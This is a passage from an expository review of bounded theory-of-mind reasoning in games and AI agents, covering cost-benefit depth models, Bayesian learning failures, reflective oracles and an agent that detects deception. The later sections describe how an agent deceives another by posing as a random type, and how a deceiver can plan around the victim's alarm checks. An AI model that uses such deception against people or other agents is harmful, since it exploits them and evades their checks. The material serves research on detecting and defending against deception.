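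In the model, c(k) is what the kth step of reasoning costs a player and v(k) is what it is worth to her. The costs are lower for more sophisticated players, while the value depends only on the payoffs of the game. A player's limit is

k̂ = min { k : c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1) }

She keeps going as long as each step is worth its cost, and stops before the first one that isn't.

This definition leaves the value of a step open. For some games, Alaoui and Penta set it to the most a player could possibly gain by changing the choice she has reached so far:

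v(k) = max over a and b of [ u(a, b) − u(a_(k−1), b) ]

Here u is her payoff, a is any choice she could make, b is any choice the other could make, and a_(k−1) is her choice after k−1 steps. Suppose Dana is playing Omar and starts at 20. If Omar named 19, she would get 20 tokens, but naming 18 would have given her 38, which is 18 more. No other number he could name would leave her with more to gain, so her first step is worth 18 tokens. The table applies the formula to the first five steps, with invented costs for Dana.

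| Step | Number reached | Cost to Dana | Value, bonus of 20 | Value, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 17 | 30 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 50 | 22 | 82 |
| 5 | 15 | 90 | 23 | 83 |

With a bonus of 20, Dana stops at order 2, because the third step costs 30 and is worth only 21. With a bonus of 80, she continues to order 4.

She may not act on everything she has worked out. She plays at her own limit or one order above the limit she attributes to Omar, whichever is lower. Suppose the bonus is 80. If she thinks he will stop at order 1, she expects him to name 19, so she names 18. If she thinks he can reason further than she can, she names 16, because that is as deep as she can reason. Her choice also depends on what she thinks he expects of her. Suppose she thinks he is capable of order 2 but expects her to name 20. She then expects him to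 name 19, so her best reply is 18. If she thought he expected her to name 19, she would name 17.

Dana would work through all four steps even if she were certain that Omar would name 20, because her limit does not depend on whom she is facing. Alaoui and Penta designed the model this way to keep a player's understanding of the game separate from her opinion of her opponent. They note that it can easily be adapted so that a player stops one step above her opponent, which would save an artificial agent effort.

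A player in the model also looks only one step ahead when deciding whether to keep reasoning. Someone who has worked out three steps of the number game may notice the pattern, and the remaining steps then take almost no effort. With the smaller bonus, Dana would stop too early to discover this. Alaoui and Penta defend this assumption by arguing that people don't know what they haven't yet thought about.

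In this model, an extra step never does any harm apart from its cost, because the player can ignore what she has learned. The order-3 receiver in the ultimatum game lost money through her extra depth because she couldn't ignore what she had learned.

### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

In a 2014 working paper with the same title, Alaoui and Penta describe testing the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. In half the sessions, they labelled the students by subject, as "math and sciences" or "humanities". In the other half, they labelled them "high" or "low" according to their scores on a test of logic puzzles. The labels were meant to influence what students expected of each other.

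Each student played the number game against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. In a third version, the opponent's number came from a game that the opponent, who had the other label, played against someone who shared it. The third version differed from the second only in what the opponent believed about the person he was playing. The bonus was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, at five cents a token, and nobody saw results until the end. The table shows the average number named.

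| Opponent | Sciences or high, bonus 20 | Sciences or high, bonus 80 | Humanities or low, bonus 20 | Humanities or low, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Other label | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Other label, playing its own kind | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

Raising the bonus lowered the numbers by a statistically significant amount in all six comparisons. Changing the opponent had much less effect. When the bonus was 20, science students and high scorers named higher numbers against the other group, as they should if they expected that group to reason less deeply, but the evidence for this was fairly weak unless the opponent was also playing someone from its own group. With a bonus of 80 the pattern disappeared, and one comparison was slightly reversed. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected everyone to think hard once enough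 money was at stake. The other group ignored the labels. This is consistent with the model, which predicts only that numbers will not move in the wrong direction, but that prediction is hard to refute because it also holds when nothing changes.

The humanities students and low scorers named the lower numbers, which would mean they reasoned more deeply if the numbers measured depth. Some of them may have chosen more haphazardly, since random choices would average 15.5. But they were not all guessing, because the most common choices in this group were still 18 and 17 when the bonus was 80.

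The larger bonus could also have changed people's choices without making them think any harder. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Omar will name 18. By naming 17 instead of a safe 20, she gives up 3 tokens for that chance of winning the bonus. Ignoring ties, the chance is worth 2 tokens on average if the bonus is 20, and 8 if it is 80. She should therefore switch to 17 when the bonus goes up, even though her reasoning hasn't changed.

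A similar doubt applies to the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt, about 80 per cent of players named numbers close to 300 when the penalty was 5, and about 80 per cent named numbers close to 180 when the penalty was 180. Alaoui and Penta attribute the change to the larger penalty giving players more incentive to reason. But they acknowledge that an order-1 player who expects the other to name a random number would also drop from 290 to 180.

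Their calibration is more persuasive. They assumed that some players are less sophisticated than others, set the share of these players at 32 per cent to fit choices in one version of the matching pennies game, and then predicted choices in Goeree and Holt's other games. In one coordination game, they predicted that 34 per cent of pairs would reach the best joint outcome, and 32 per cent did.

### Do people think less deeply in harder games?

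Each step of reasoning takes more effort in a complicated game, so people might take fewer steps. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options. Each person played 20 of them, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games.

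The researchers scored each explanation of these choices on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a neural network trained to predict the choices directly scores 100.

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Players choose the game-theoretic equilibrium | 22 |
| Players reason at order 1, equally noisily in every game | 82 |
| Players reason at order 2, equally noisily in every game | 86 |
| Players reason at order 2, more noisily in some games than in others | 96 |
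| Both the order and the noise vary from game to game | 97 |

Noise here means how often people miss the better option. The choice rule is the same as in the ultimatum game simulations, and a player's precision is the inverse of the temperature. If one option is better by 5 points, a player with a precision of 0.5 chooses it 92 per cent of the time, and one with a precision of 0.1 only 62 per cent of the time. Letting the noise vary between games improved the score by ten points. Letting the order vary as well added only one more point, so harder games seem to make people less reliable at each step without making them take fewer steps.

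Zhu and colleagues also built an index of each game's complexity from its payoffs. According to the supplement to the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), two influences on the noise in people's choices were strongest. Choices were noisier when the players' best possible payoffs were more unequal, and less noisy when an equilibrium was also the best outcome for both players. The number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium mattered about half as much as either. Together, the features in the index explained a third of the variation in noise. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their choices, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

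These games are not ideal for detecting changes in depth, because a single game with two options can separate at most two orders. Zhu and colleagues also analysed the share of people who chose each option, not individual players. If half the players reason at order 1 and half at order 2, and the two orders favour different options, the group splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Some of what they measured as noise could therefore be a mixture of depths. Still, an agent that deals with people in a complicated situation has better reason to be less confident in its predictions than to assume that they reason at a lower order.

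People's depth of reasoning varies between types of game. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) cites several recent experiments in which the same person's depth was not very stable from one game to another. It was more stable when people knew they were facing robots of a given level. In the paper's own experiment, the messages people wrote to team-mates showed some stability, even where their choices in different games appeared unrelated. Depth may therefore seem to change partly because beliefs about the opponent change, as Alaoui and Penta's separation of depth from beliefs would suggest.

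Their assumption that reasoning is easier for some people than for others also has some support. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, asked players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma for their whole strategy and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial share of the players as order 1 or order 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted deeper reasoning.

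### Going deeper only while confidence grows

In Alaoui and Penta's model, the value of a step of reasoning depends on what it could earn the player, but in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), the companion to Gurney's rule for when to mentalise, it depends on how much confidence the step adds. The paper sets out how an agent could infer what someone believes from what that person has seen and heard, in what order, and from whom.

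In one example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but a friend Sam trusts has told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. The agent constructs possible accounts of her beliefs, such as "she expects chocolate" and "she expects popcorn". It scores each from 0 to 1 on how well it explains her actions, given what she knows and how much she trusts each source.

The agent can also add depth. At depth 1 it represents Sam's beliefs, at depth 2 her beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on, so depth corresponds to order. The expected gain from depth k is

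ΔC(k) = E[C | depth k] − E[C | depth k − 1]

where C is confidence. The agent stops when the gain falls below a cost threshold κ, which Gurney and Marsella set at 0.05 in their simulation. If it expects a confidence of 0.80 at depth 1, 0.92 at depth 2 and 0.95 at depth 3, the second level is worth adding and the third is not. In Sam's case it stops at depth 1.

Two fixed caps can stop the agent sooner. It never goes deeper than its own capacity or the capacity it attributes to the other person. At each depth k from 2 onward, it can explore at most S · ρ^k branches, rounded down, where S is its own capacity and ρ sets how fast the limit shrinks. With the default values of S = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the limit at depth 2 is 0.75, which rounds down to zero, so the agent never gets past depth 1, whatever the gain would be. Even at the maximum capacity of 6, it would stop after depth 2. Gurney and Marsella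 describe these values as illustrative and raise ρ to 0.8 for a test that needs a second level.

The meaning of "confidence" is a greater difficulty. In the simulation, the confidence after n candidates with fits f₁ to f_n is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_n)

Three poor candidates, each with a fit of 0.4, together produce a confidence of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. By default, the agent accepts its best candidate immediately if confidence exceeds 0.90. If it runs out of attempts, it rejects that candidate if confidence is below 0.50 and otherwise accepts it as a low-confidence answer. It would therefore accept one of these three after its last attempt, although it would have rejected any of them alone.

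Gurney and Marsella state that the figure of 0.78 would express confidence in the whole search, not the probability that the chosen account is correct. Confidence rises when the agent has found explanations for the behaviour, even contradictory ones. Only the fit scores determine which account the agent chooses.

That makes this confidence score a poor guide to how deep to reason. Two rival explanations that both fit at 0.9 yield a confidence of 0.99, while one that fits at 0.9 with a rival at 0.1 yields only 0.91. The agent is more confident in the first case, even though it can't tell which explanation is right. A deeper level that only added explanations could therefore pass the threshold without improving any predictions. The gap between the best and second-best fit would be more informative. So would the expected improvement in the agent's next decision, which would also account for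 the stakes, whereas κ is the same for a guess about a bag of popcorn as for a near-collision.

When the agent rejects a result, it gives less weight to the relationships the failed account relied on, and this effect lasts. With the default settings, one rejection of strength 1 cuts the credibility of such a relationship from 1 to 0.59, and it can later recover only to 0.83. An observer who insists that Sam expects pickles would drop the idea more easily next time.

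The simulation shows that the definitions work together in a running program. Gurney and Marsella have not compared the simulation with human behaviour, and they do not explain how an agent would predict how much confidence it would gain from a level it has not yet built.

### Learning to regulate depth

Alon identifies two unsolved problems: having the correct model of the other agent, and adapting the level of reasoning to that agent and the situation. Alon argues that people can't be building a detailed model of everyone they meet, or doing demanding recursive reasoning when they don't need to, and that artificial agents shouldn't either.

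| Part of the programme | Status |
|---|---|
| The buyer who hides her preferences and the seller who learns to distrust her | built and simulated |
| The receiver who over-mentalises in the ultimatum game | built and simulated |
| The ℵ-IPOMDP, which detects that its model of the other is failing and falls back on a prepared policy | built and simulated |
| A model that matches its order to the other agent and the situation at a reasonable cost | planned |
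| A study of the cues that make agents change their order | planned |
| A monitor that regulates the order through meta-learning | planned |

The finished parts show why agents need to regulate how deeply they reason about others, and the ℵ-IPOMDP can already abandon nested reasoning when it fails. But it does not search for the right order of reasoning, which the planned parts are meant to do.

The study of cues is meant to explain what triggers a shift and when the shift is a mistake. Alon's example is an agent that misreads a cooperative task as competitive and so over-mentalises. It might suspect a trick when a partner offers help. If such misreadings are a common cause of over-mentalising, improving how an agent recognises the type of situation could help more than improving its nested reasoning.

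The monitor would then use the study's findings. Alon intends to draw on meta-learning, in which a system learns from many tasks how to adjust its own learning or reasoning, and on self-regulation theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people monitor and correct their own behaviour. The result should be a single model that reproduces human theory of mind and can be added to AI agents.

Alon does not yet specify what the monitor would observe or what would count as success. Rewards alone might not be enough, because an agent observes only the rewards it gets at the order it is using. A monitor trained on many ultimatum games could learn that a lower order earns more with some senders, but only if it sometimes tried a lower order.

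### Does deciding how much to think take too much thought?

All these proposals face an old objection. Deciding whether to think further is itself thinking and takes effort, so the agent should first decide whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end.

Alaoui and Penta avoid the problem by claiming only that people behave *as if* they compared costs and benefits. The comparison describes how people's reasoning responds to incentives, and their players don't solve an optimisation problem. This is a fair answer for an economist who wants to predict choices, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to write a program that decides when to stop reasoning.

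Their one-step-ahead rule is more useful for that purpose. The agent compares two numbers before each step instead of planning all its reasoning in advance. In the number game, it can compute the value of a step by checking 100 pairs of choices, without any nested reasoning. But in a long interaction, finding the most it could gain may itself require a lot of planning.

Another reply is that an agent can learn the rule in advance. It would do the learning once, during training, and afterwards use a quick calculation to decide how deeply to reason. Alon's monitor would presumably work this way. But a learned rule may fail in situations unlike those in training, where a good decision about depth could matter most.

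Agents can also rely on cues that are easy to check, such as the size of the stakes, the time available or a run of failed predictions. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which people under time pressure or mental load were more likely to assume that others were acting out of habit. They also describe a system that infers another agent's goal with a fast method, then decides whether to keep the answer or use a slower method that might improve it. But an opponent can manipulate cues. For example, the sender who pretends to act at random gives the receiver a reason to stop thinking about his intentions.

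Only a fixed cap is guaranteed to end the regress, because it requires no decision. But it also ignores the situation, and a badly chosen cap can make a more careful rule irrelevant, as happens with the default settings of the Theory of Mind Utility.

The objection rules out an agent that optimises every decision about its own thinking, but a useful agent needs only a check that saves more work than it takes. For the IPOMDP agent with five candidate models per level, the third level adds 100 planning problems. A check that takes as much work as one of these problems, and never skips a level the agent needs, would save work overall if it ruled out the third level in more than 1% of decisions. A check that sometimes skips a necessary level would also have to save enough to make up for those mistakes, and a single mistake could lead to a large loss against an opponent who exploits shallow reasoning.

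## What if the agent's model of the other is wrong?

An agent can stop at a sensible depth and still predict badly, because depth is only one part of its model of the other. Suppose Dana expects Omar to pull over on the narrow road, and he drives on. She could have been wrong about him in at least five ways:

| What Dana got wrong | What she assumed | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| His order | He reasons at order 1 | He reasons at order 2 and expects her to pull over |
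| His preferences | He hates scratches as much as she does | He drives an old van and doesn't care |
| His prior beliefs | He knows nothing about her | A neighbour told him that she always gives way |
| How random he is | He always does what his reasoning recommends | He usually pulls over, but his mind was elsewhere |
| The game he thinks he is playing | Neither driver has priority | He believes that his direction has priority |

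Omar's manoeuvre fits all five explanations, but they lead to different predictions. He will probably pull over next time if he was distracted, but he won't if he thinks he has priority. An agent that allows for only one kind of error will attribute everything to that error. For example, a hunter who is uncertain only about how deeply her partner reasons mistakes his concern for her as a sign of deep reasoning. Similarly, an assistant that misjudges how random a person's choices are can misjudge what she wants.

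*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes two more sources of error. The other agent's behaviour may change while the modelling agent is learning about it, and it may depend on facts that the modelling agent ignores. If Omar gives way only when his children are in the car, and Dana's model leaves out the children, his behaviour will look random to her.

The amount of randomness an agent assumes also determines how quickly it gives up a hypothesis. If Dana assumes that order-1 players never make mistakes, one slip by Omar reduces the probability that he is order 1 to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. If she allows for occasional slips, as she did in rock-paper-scissors, his next typical order-1 move can make up for it. If an agent assumes too much randomness, almost any behaviour fits each hypothesis, and the agent learns little.

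Allowing for every kind of error at once takes a lot of computation. Three orders of theory of mind, three sets of preferences, three prior beliefs, three amounts of randomness and two games already make 162 combinations. Alon and colleagues (2026) set the problem aside by assuming that an agent's hypotheses about shallower opponents are complete and its starting beliefs are sound, so only deception can mislead it. This assumption isolates the effect of deception, but it isn't guaranteed to hold outside a simulation.

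### How an agent becomes certain of something false

An agent that relies on Bayes' rule gets no warning when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Suppose another agent cooperates half the time, at random. Ours considers only two possible rates of cooperation, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After 100 observations at the true rate, 50 of them cooperative, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

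(0.4 / 0.7)^50 · (0.6 / 0.3)^50 ≈ 793

The agent is now 99.9 per cent sure of a rate that is wrong, and further observations only make it surer.

| Observations, half of them cooperative | Odds for 0.4 over 0.7 | Chance of at least this much cooperation if the rate were 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 793 to 1 | 3% |
| 400 | 400 billion to 1 | 0.003% |

The odds compare only the two hypotheses, and 0.4 is closer to the truth than 0.7. The last column compares 0.4 with the behaviour itself. After 400 observations the evidence against 0.4 is overwhelming, but an agent using Bayes' rule still favours 0.4 because 0.7 fits even worse.

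The error affects only some decisions. If the agent should rely on the other agent whenever the rate is above 0.45, it will keep choosing wrongly, but if the cut-off is 0.3 or 0.6, it will choose correctly despite its false belief.

The agent would have corrected its mistake if it had started with a little doubt. Suppose it had assigned a probability of 1 per cent to a rate of 0.5 and divided the rest equally between the other two rates. After 100 observations it would still favour 0.4 over 0.5 by about 6 to 1, but after 400 it would favour 0.5 by about 70 to 1.

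### Why the truth can be impossible to include

Adding the right hypothesis is easy when it is a number between 0 and 1, but harder when it describes another mind, because that mind may contain a model of the agent.

An order-2 agent's hypotheses contain opponents of order 1. An order-3 opponent has a full model of an order-2 agent, including all of that agent's hypotheses. To represent this opponent, the order-2 agent would need a hypothesis that contains all the agent's hypotheses, including itself. The agent could avoid this by reasoning at order 4, but an order-5 opponent would then have a full model of it and create the same problem. Alon and colleagues describe this as a problem of self-reference, because the agent would have to model itself from the other's perspective, outside its own hierarchy.

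Simulating the other agent doesn't avoid the problem. If each of two agents tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

Players with different orders of theory of mind sometimes make the same move, so an agent may still predict a deeper opponent correctly even though its model of that opponent is wrong.

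No agent can learn to predict every opponent, however many levels of reasoning it uses. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers an opponent who chooses between left and right. The opponent goes left whenever the agent's method gives left a probability of 50 per cent or less, and right otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. An opponent like this exists for every method of prediction.

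### Learning and optimising at the same time

An agent might only need to predict opponents who are trying to do well themselves. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about games that repeat for ever. Suppose that every player chooses the best response to her beliefs, and that she gives some probability, however small, to what the others actually do. The players will then learn to predict each other, and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists call the condition on beliefs a grain of truth, and the 1 per cent in the example above satisfied it.

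*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other to cooperate until a particular round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's real strategy is one the other considered possible. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

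Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that this difficulty is common. In a large class of games, no sets of strategies can meet three conditions at once:

- learnability: each player can learn to predict any strategy she considers possible
- consistency: each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible
- diversity: a set that contains a strategy also contains simple variations on it, so nobody has tailored the set to one outcome.

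Suppose Dana and Omar repeatedly play matching pennies, in which she wins if their coins show the same side and he wins if they differ. Each is certain that the other plays heads at some fixed but unknown rate. They have ruled out no rate and could learn any fixed one. But each player changes their own play as they learn about the other, so neither plays at a fixed rate. Nachbar observes that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other, which is exactly what every player believes in the level-k model.

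The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any strategy Dana might use, Omar has one that would make her regret hers if she learned to predict it. If she always plays heads, the twin is to always play tails, which wins Omar every round. If Dana can learn to predict the twin, she would eventually do better by switching, so always playing heads was not a best response to her beliefs. When the sets are diverse, every strategy has a twin in the other player's set, and no strategy in either set is a best response. In the later version of the 1996 paper, Nachbar (1997) concludes that players who optimise in such games will each choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

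Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that learnability is too strong a requirement. On the narrow road, the evil twin of a driver who never gives way is another driver who never gives way. The twin harms himself as much as Dana, so a driver who was learning and optimising would not keep this up, and Dana doesn't need to be able to predict him. If players only have to predict behaviour that results from optimising, learning becomes possible in many coordination games. Learning remains a problem in matching pennies, where the evil twin benefits from his behaviour.

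*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on Norman's result. It proves that language-model agents will eventually play close to an equilibrium without special training if they update their beliefs as Bayesians do and learn to respond well. The proof assumes a grain of truth and doesn't cover games like rock-paper-scissors. Kang also tested the model Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five repeated games, and the results matched the theory. But a model can probably predict a copy of itself more easily than a different agent, so these tests are weak evidence about agents whose hypotheses about the other agent are all wrong.

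### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. They give every agent access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions like "will this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may also use the oracle, even for questions about itself.

This seems to allow a paradox. A program could use the oracle to predict its own output, 0 or 1, and then produce the other one, which would make any fixed answer false. The oracle therefore gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition allows the oracle to answer at random in such borderline cases.

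An agent can use the oracle to find out which of two actions is worth more to it. If they are worth the same, the oracle's answer may be random. Two players of matching pennies can therefore become unpredictable to each other even though each is only trying to maximise its reward.

Programs with such an oracle can carry out every strategy an ordinary computer could follow. They can also carry out best responses to beliefs about the full set of strategies available to such programs, so the agents can model each other without any of them having to be a level above the rest.

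*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out. The theorem also requires that for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a similar one that does not, and some of the oracle strategies have no such counterpart. The paper also completes the 2016 argument by proving that ordinary Bayesian players who use the oracle will come close to equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know.

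A grain of truth is not enough when agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The first wins when the coins match and repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though either could win every round with a simple change. Neither tries, because each began almost certain that any departure from its routine would end all reward forever. What they observe never contradicts this belief, so they stay stuck, much as the order-3 receiver does in the ultimatum game.

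Agents can escape by Thompson sampling, which means occasionally picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly the agent believes each one, and acting as if it were true. Both groups prove that agents that explore this way become increasingly likely to play close to an equilibrium, even in an unknown game. But a random experiment could permanently disable the agent, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025).

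Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also predict their own actions and treat themselves as part of the world. Such an agent's predictor already accounts for mutual prediction, so the agent doesn't need to work through the levels one by one. They call this infinite-order theory of mind. In their view, an extra level of explicit reasoning adds computation but no new information about the other agent, and is useful only because real predictors are imperfect.

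None of these agents could run on a real computer. At best, Wyeth and colleagues can offer a procedure whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer, with no way to tell when they have settled. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and they don't know how much its performance would suffer. All the agents also have to use the same oracle, which amounts to agreeing in advance on how to resolve every case of mutual prediction. Agents from different companies meeting for the first time would have no such agreement.

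A newer result requires only a partial model of the other agent. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no pattern that a computer could reproduce. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that uses every computable explanation and gives the simplest the most weight, can fail to learn the repetition rule. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle does learn it.

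The proof constructs a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle, the hybrid is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses, which limits how far the predictor can fall behind it:

total shortfall ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

Here the shortfall is the sum of log(hybrid's probability / predictor's probability) over the bits that actually occur, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hybrid, and C is a constant. Each time the predictor gives only 50 per cent to a bit that the rule correctly predicts with certainty, it adds ln 2 to the shortfall, so under the bound this can happen at most K + C times, however long the sequence. Similarly, an agent with this predictor could learn that Omar always pulls over when Dana flashes her lights, even if none of its models could predict the rest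 of his driving.

### Remedies for real agents

An agent without an oracle can spread its beliefs over all the lower orders, as suggested earlier for the order-3 receiver. This protects it from overestimating the other's depth, but not from deeper opponents or from wrong assumptions about preferences, prior beliefs or the game. The agent could also add a random type to cover everything else, but that is risky, because the order-2 sender deceived the receiver by posing as a random type.

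Agents can also test a model against the other's behaviour during play, as in the last column of the table above. In a method Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed in 2015, the agent compares the other's actions with those its model would have produced, and rejects the model if the difference is too large to be due to chance. The agent can combine several measures of the difference, and it learns during the interaction how much each would vary if the model were correct.

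Using several measures is important because a single one is easy to satisfy. An opponent who always alternates between two actions passes any test of whether he chooses each half the time, yet he is completely predictable. Counting his switches would reveal the pattern, since he switches on every move, while a random player would switch about 50 times in 100 moves.

The agent also has to decide how much evidence it needs before it rejects its model. The agent in the earlier example would reject the rate of 0.4 after 100 observations at a threshold of 5 per cent, but would need more observations at 1 per cent. A lenient threshold causes false alarms, however. An agent that tests 20 separate batches of moves at 5 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of rejecting a correct model at least once.

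A test of this kind would not have helped the two agents stuck in matching pennies, because their false beliefs were only about what would happen if they acted differently. When a model fails a test, the agent also doesn't learn which part of it is wrong. If Dana rejects her model of Omar, she still doesn't know whether to change the order or the preferences she attributes to him, or her idea of the game he is playing. Albrecht and Stone list model revision by the agent itself as one of the field's open problems.

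An agent that learns a new model from data doesn't have to guess what was wrong with the old one, but it needs many observations. Suppose each player has two possible actions, and the other chooses according to what both did in the last three rounds. There are 4^3 = 64 such histories. Estimating the probability of an action to within about 10 percentage points takes up to 100 observations of each history, or 6,400 rounds in total, and the other may change in the meantime. Learning can also require too much computation. One common approach represents the other as a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states, but finding the smallest machine that fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

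The agent must also notice when it needs to start learning again. Alon and colleagues discuss a method by Yu and others that learns from experience how to respond to opponents that reason more deeply. The method cannot detect when an opponent has moved beyond the agent's own order, so nothing triggers retraining. A statistical test could trigger it, but the agent would still need time to learn. An agent that rejects its model in the eighth round of a 12-round ultimatum game has only four rounds left, so it needs a way to act sensibly without a model of the other, such as the prepared policy of the ℵ-IPOMDP.

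## Can an agent defend itself against one that reasons more deeply?

An agent that cannot model a deeper opponent can still notice when its predictions about that opponent fail. Guard ants may let a parasite into the colony because it looks like an ant, but they could still catch it by noticing that it feasts and never works. Alon and colleagues use this comparison to introduce the ℵ-IPOMDP, an IPOMDP agent with an alarm that triggers a fallback policy, so the agent never has to work out how the other is deceiving it. The Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ) labels the types that the agent cannot model.

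Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions: the deceiver does at least as well as it would by being honest, the policy gives the victim a false belief, the victim is worse off for acting on it, and the victim doesn't notice. The alarm targets the last condition. The fallback policy targets the first, because no agent would bother to deceive another if it gained nothing by doing so.

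The design accounts for a deceiver that knows exactly how the alarm works and plans around it. Even this deceiver must at some point behave differently from the agent it imitates, because otherwise it would gain nothing from the disguise.

### Two checks on every type

After each round, the agent runs two checks on every type it can model. The first is whether the other's moves are typical of that type. If the type chooses independently each round, the agent can simply count moves. A move passes if

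|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ · expected frequency

where δ is the tolerance. Counting works badly in short games. Over the 12 rounds of the ultimatum game, a random sender should make each of the 11 possible offers about once, but on average it will leave out three or four of them altogether, and each of those is 100 per cent below its expected frequency. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the round. Counting also ignores the order of the moves, which matters for a threshold sender, whose offers depend on the replies it gets.

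For the ultimatum game they use gzip, a common program that shrinks files by replacing repeated passages with short references. The agent simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type in question, compresses each one, and does the same with the offers it has actually received. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones. With δ at 0.1, the middle 80 per cent pass, and with δ at 0.3 only the middle 40 per cent do. (A higher δ is therefore stricter here, although it is more lenient in the counting rule.)

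The second check tests whether the agent has earned about as much as it should have. The agent simulates the rewards it would have collected from each type, adds them up, and tests whether its real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles, so a total that is too high also fails.

If a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game, because the agent assumes that nobody changes type during play. The alarm goes off when it has ruled out every type.

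### A short run of offers

Suppose an order-2 sender (DoM(1)) plays an order-1 receiver (DoM(0)) whose threshold is zero. The sender pretends to be random by offering 0.3, then drops its offer to 0.1. The receiver accepts every offer, as she should with a random sender.

The first offer leaves only the random sender, because either threshold sender would almost certainly have paid her less. The table compares the offers with what a truly random sender would produce. It uses the number of different offers as a stand-in for gzip, since more repetitive sequences compress further.

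| Round | Offer | Total received | Random senders who would have paid no more | Different offers so far | Random senders with no more variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 36% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% | 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1% | 2 | 5% |

With both settings at 0.1, the reward check rules out the random sender after round 3, one round earlier than the variety check would have. With both at 0.3, the reward check fails after round 2.

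In the simulations, too, the reward check usually triggered the alarm first, except when its range was wide. Under Bayes' rule alone, a random sender would have remained the more likely explanation, since these offers fit a threshold sender far worse.

### What to do once the alarm has gone off

The agent now knows its model is wrong but has no better one, so it switches to a policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the other agent. Alon and colleagues use a different policy for each kind of game.

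In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent plays minimax, which means it picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Minimax would not help the receiver in the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer leaves her with nothing, so the cautious choice is to accept any offer, which is what the deceiver wants. In mixed-motive games, the agent instead uses a grim trigger, which means it permanently stops cooperating. The receiver then refuses every remaining offer, and neither player earns anything more.

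### Why the threat has to be visible in advance

Refusing forever costs the receiver money and cannot undo the deception. The threat of refusal helps her only if the sender predicts it and behaves better to avoid it. The order-2 sender can do so because the deeper reasoning that made the deception possible also lets it simulate the receiver, including her alarm.

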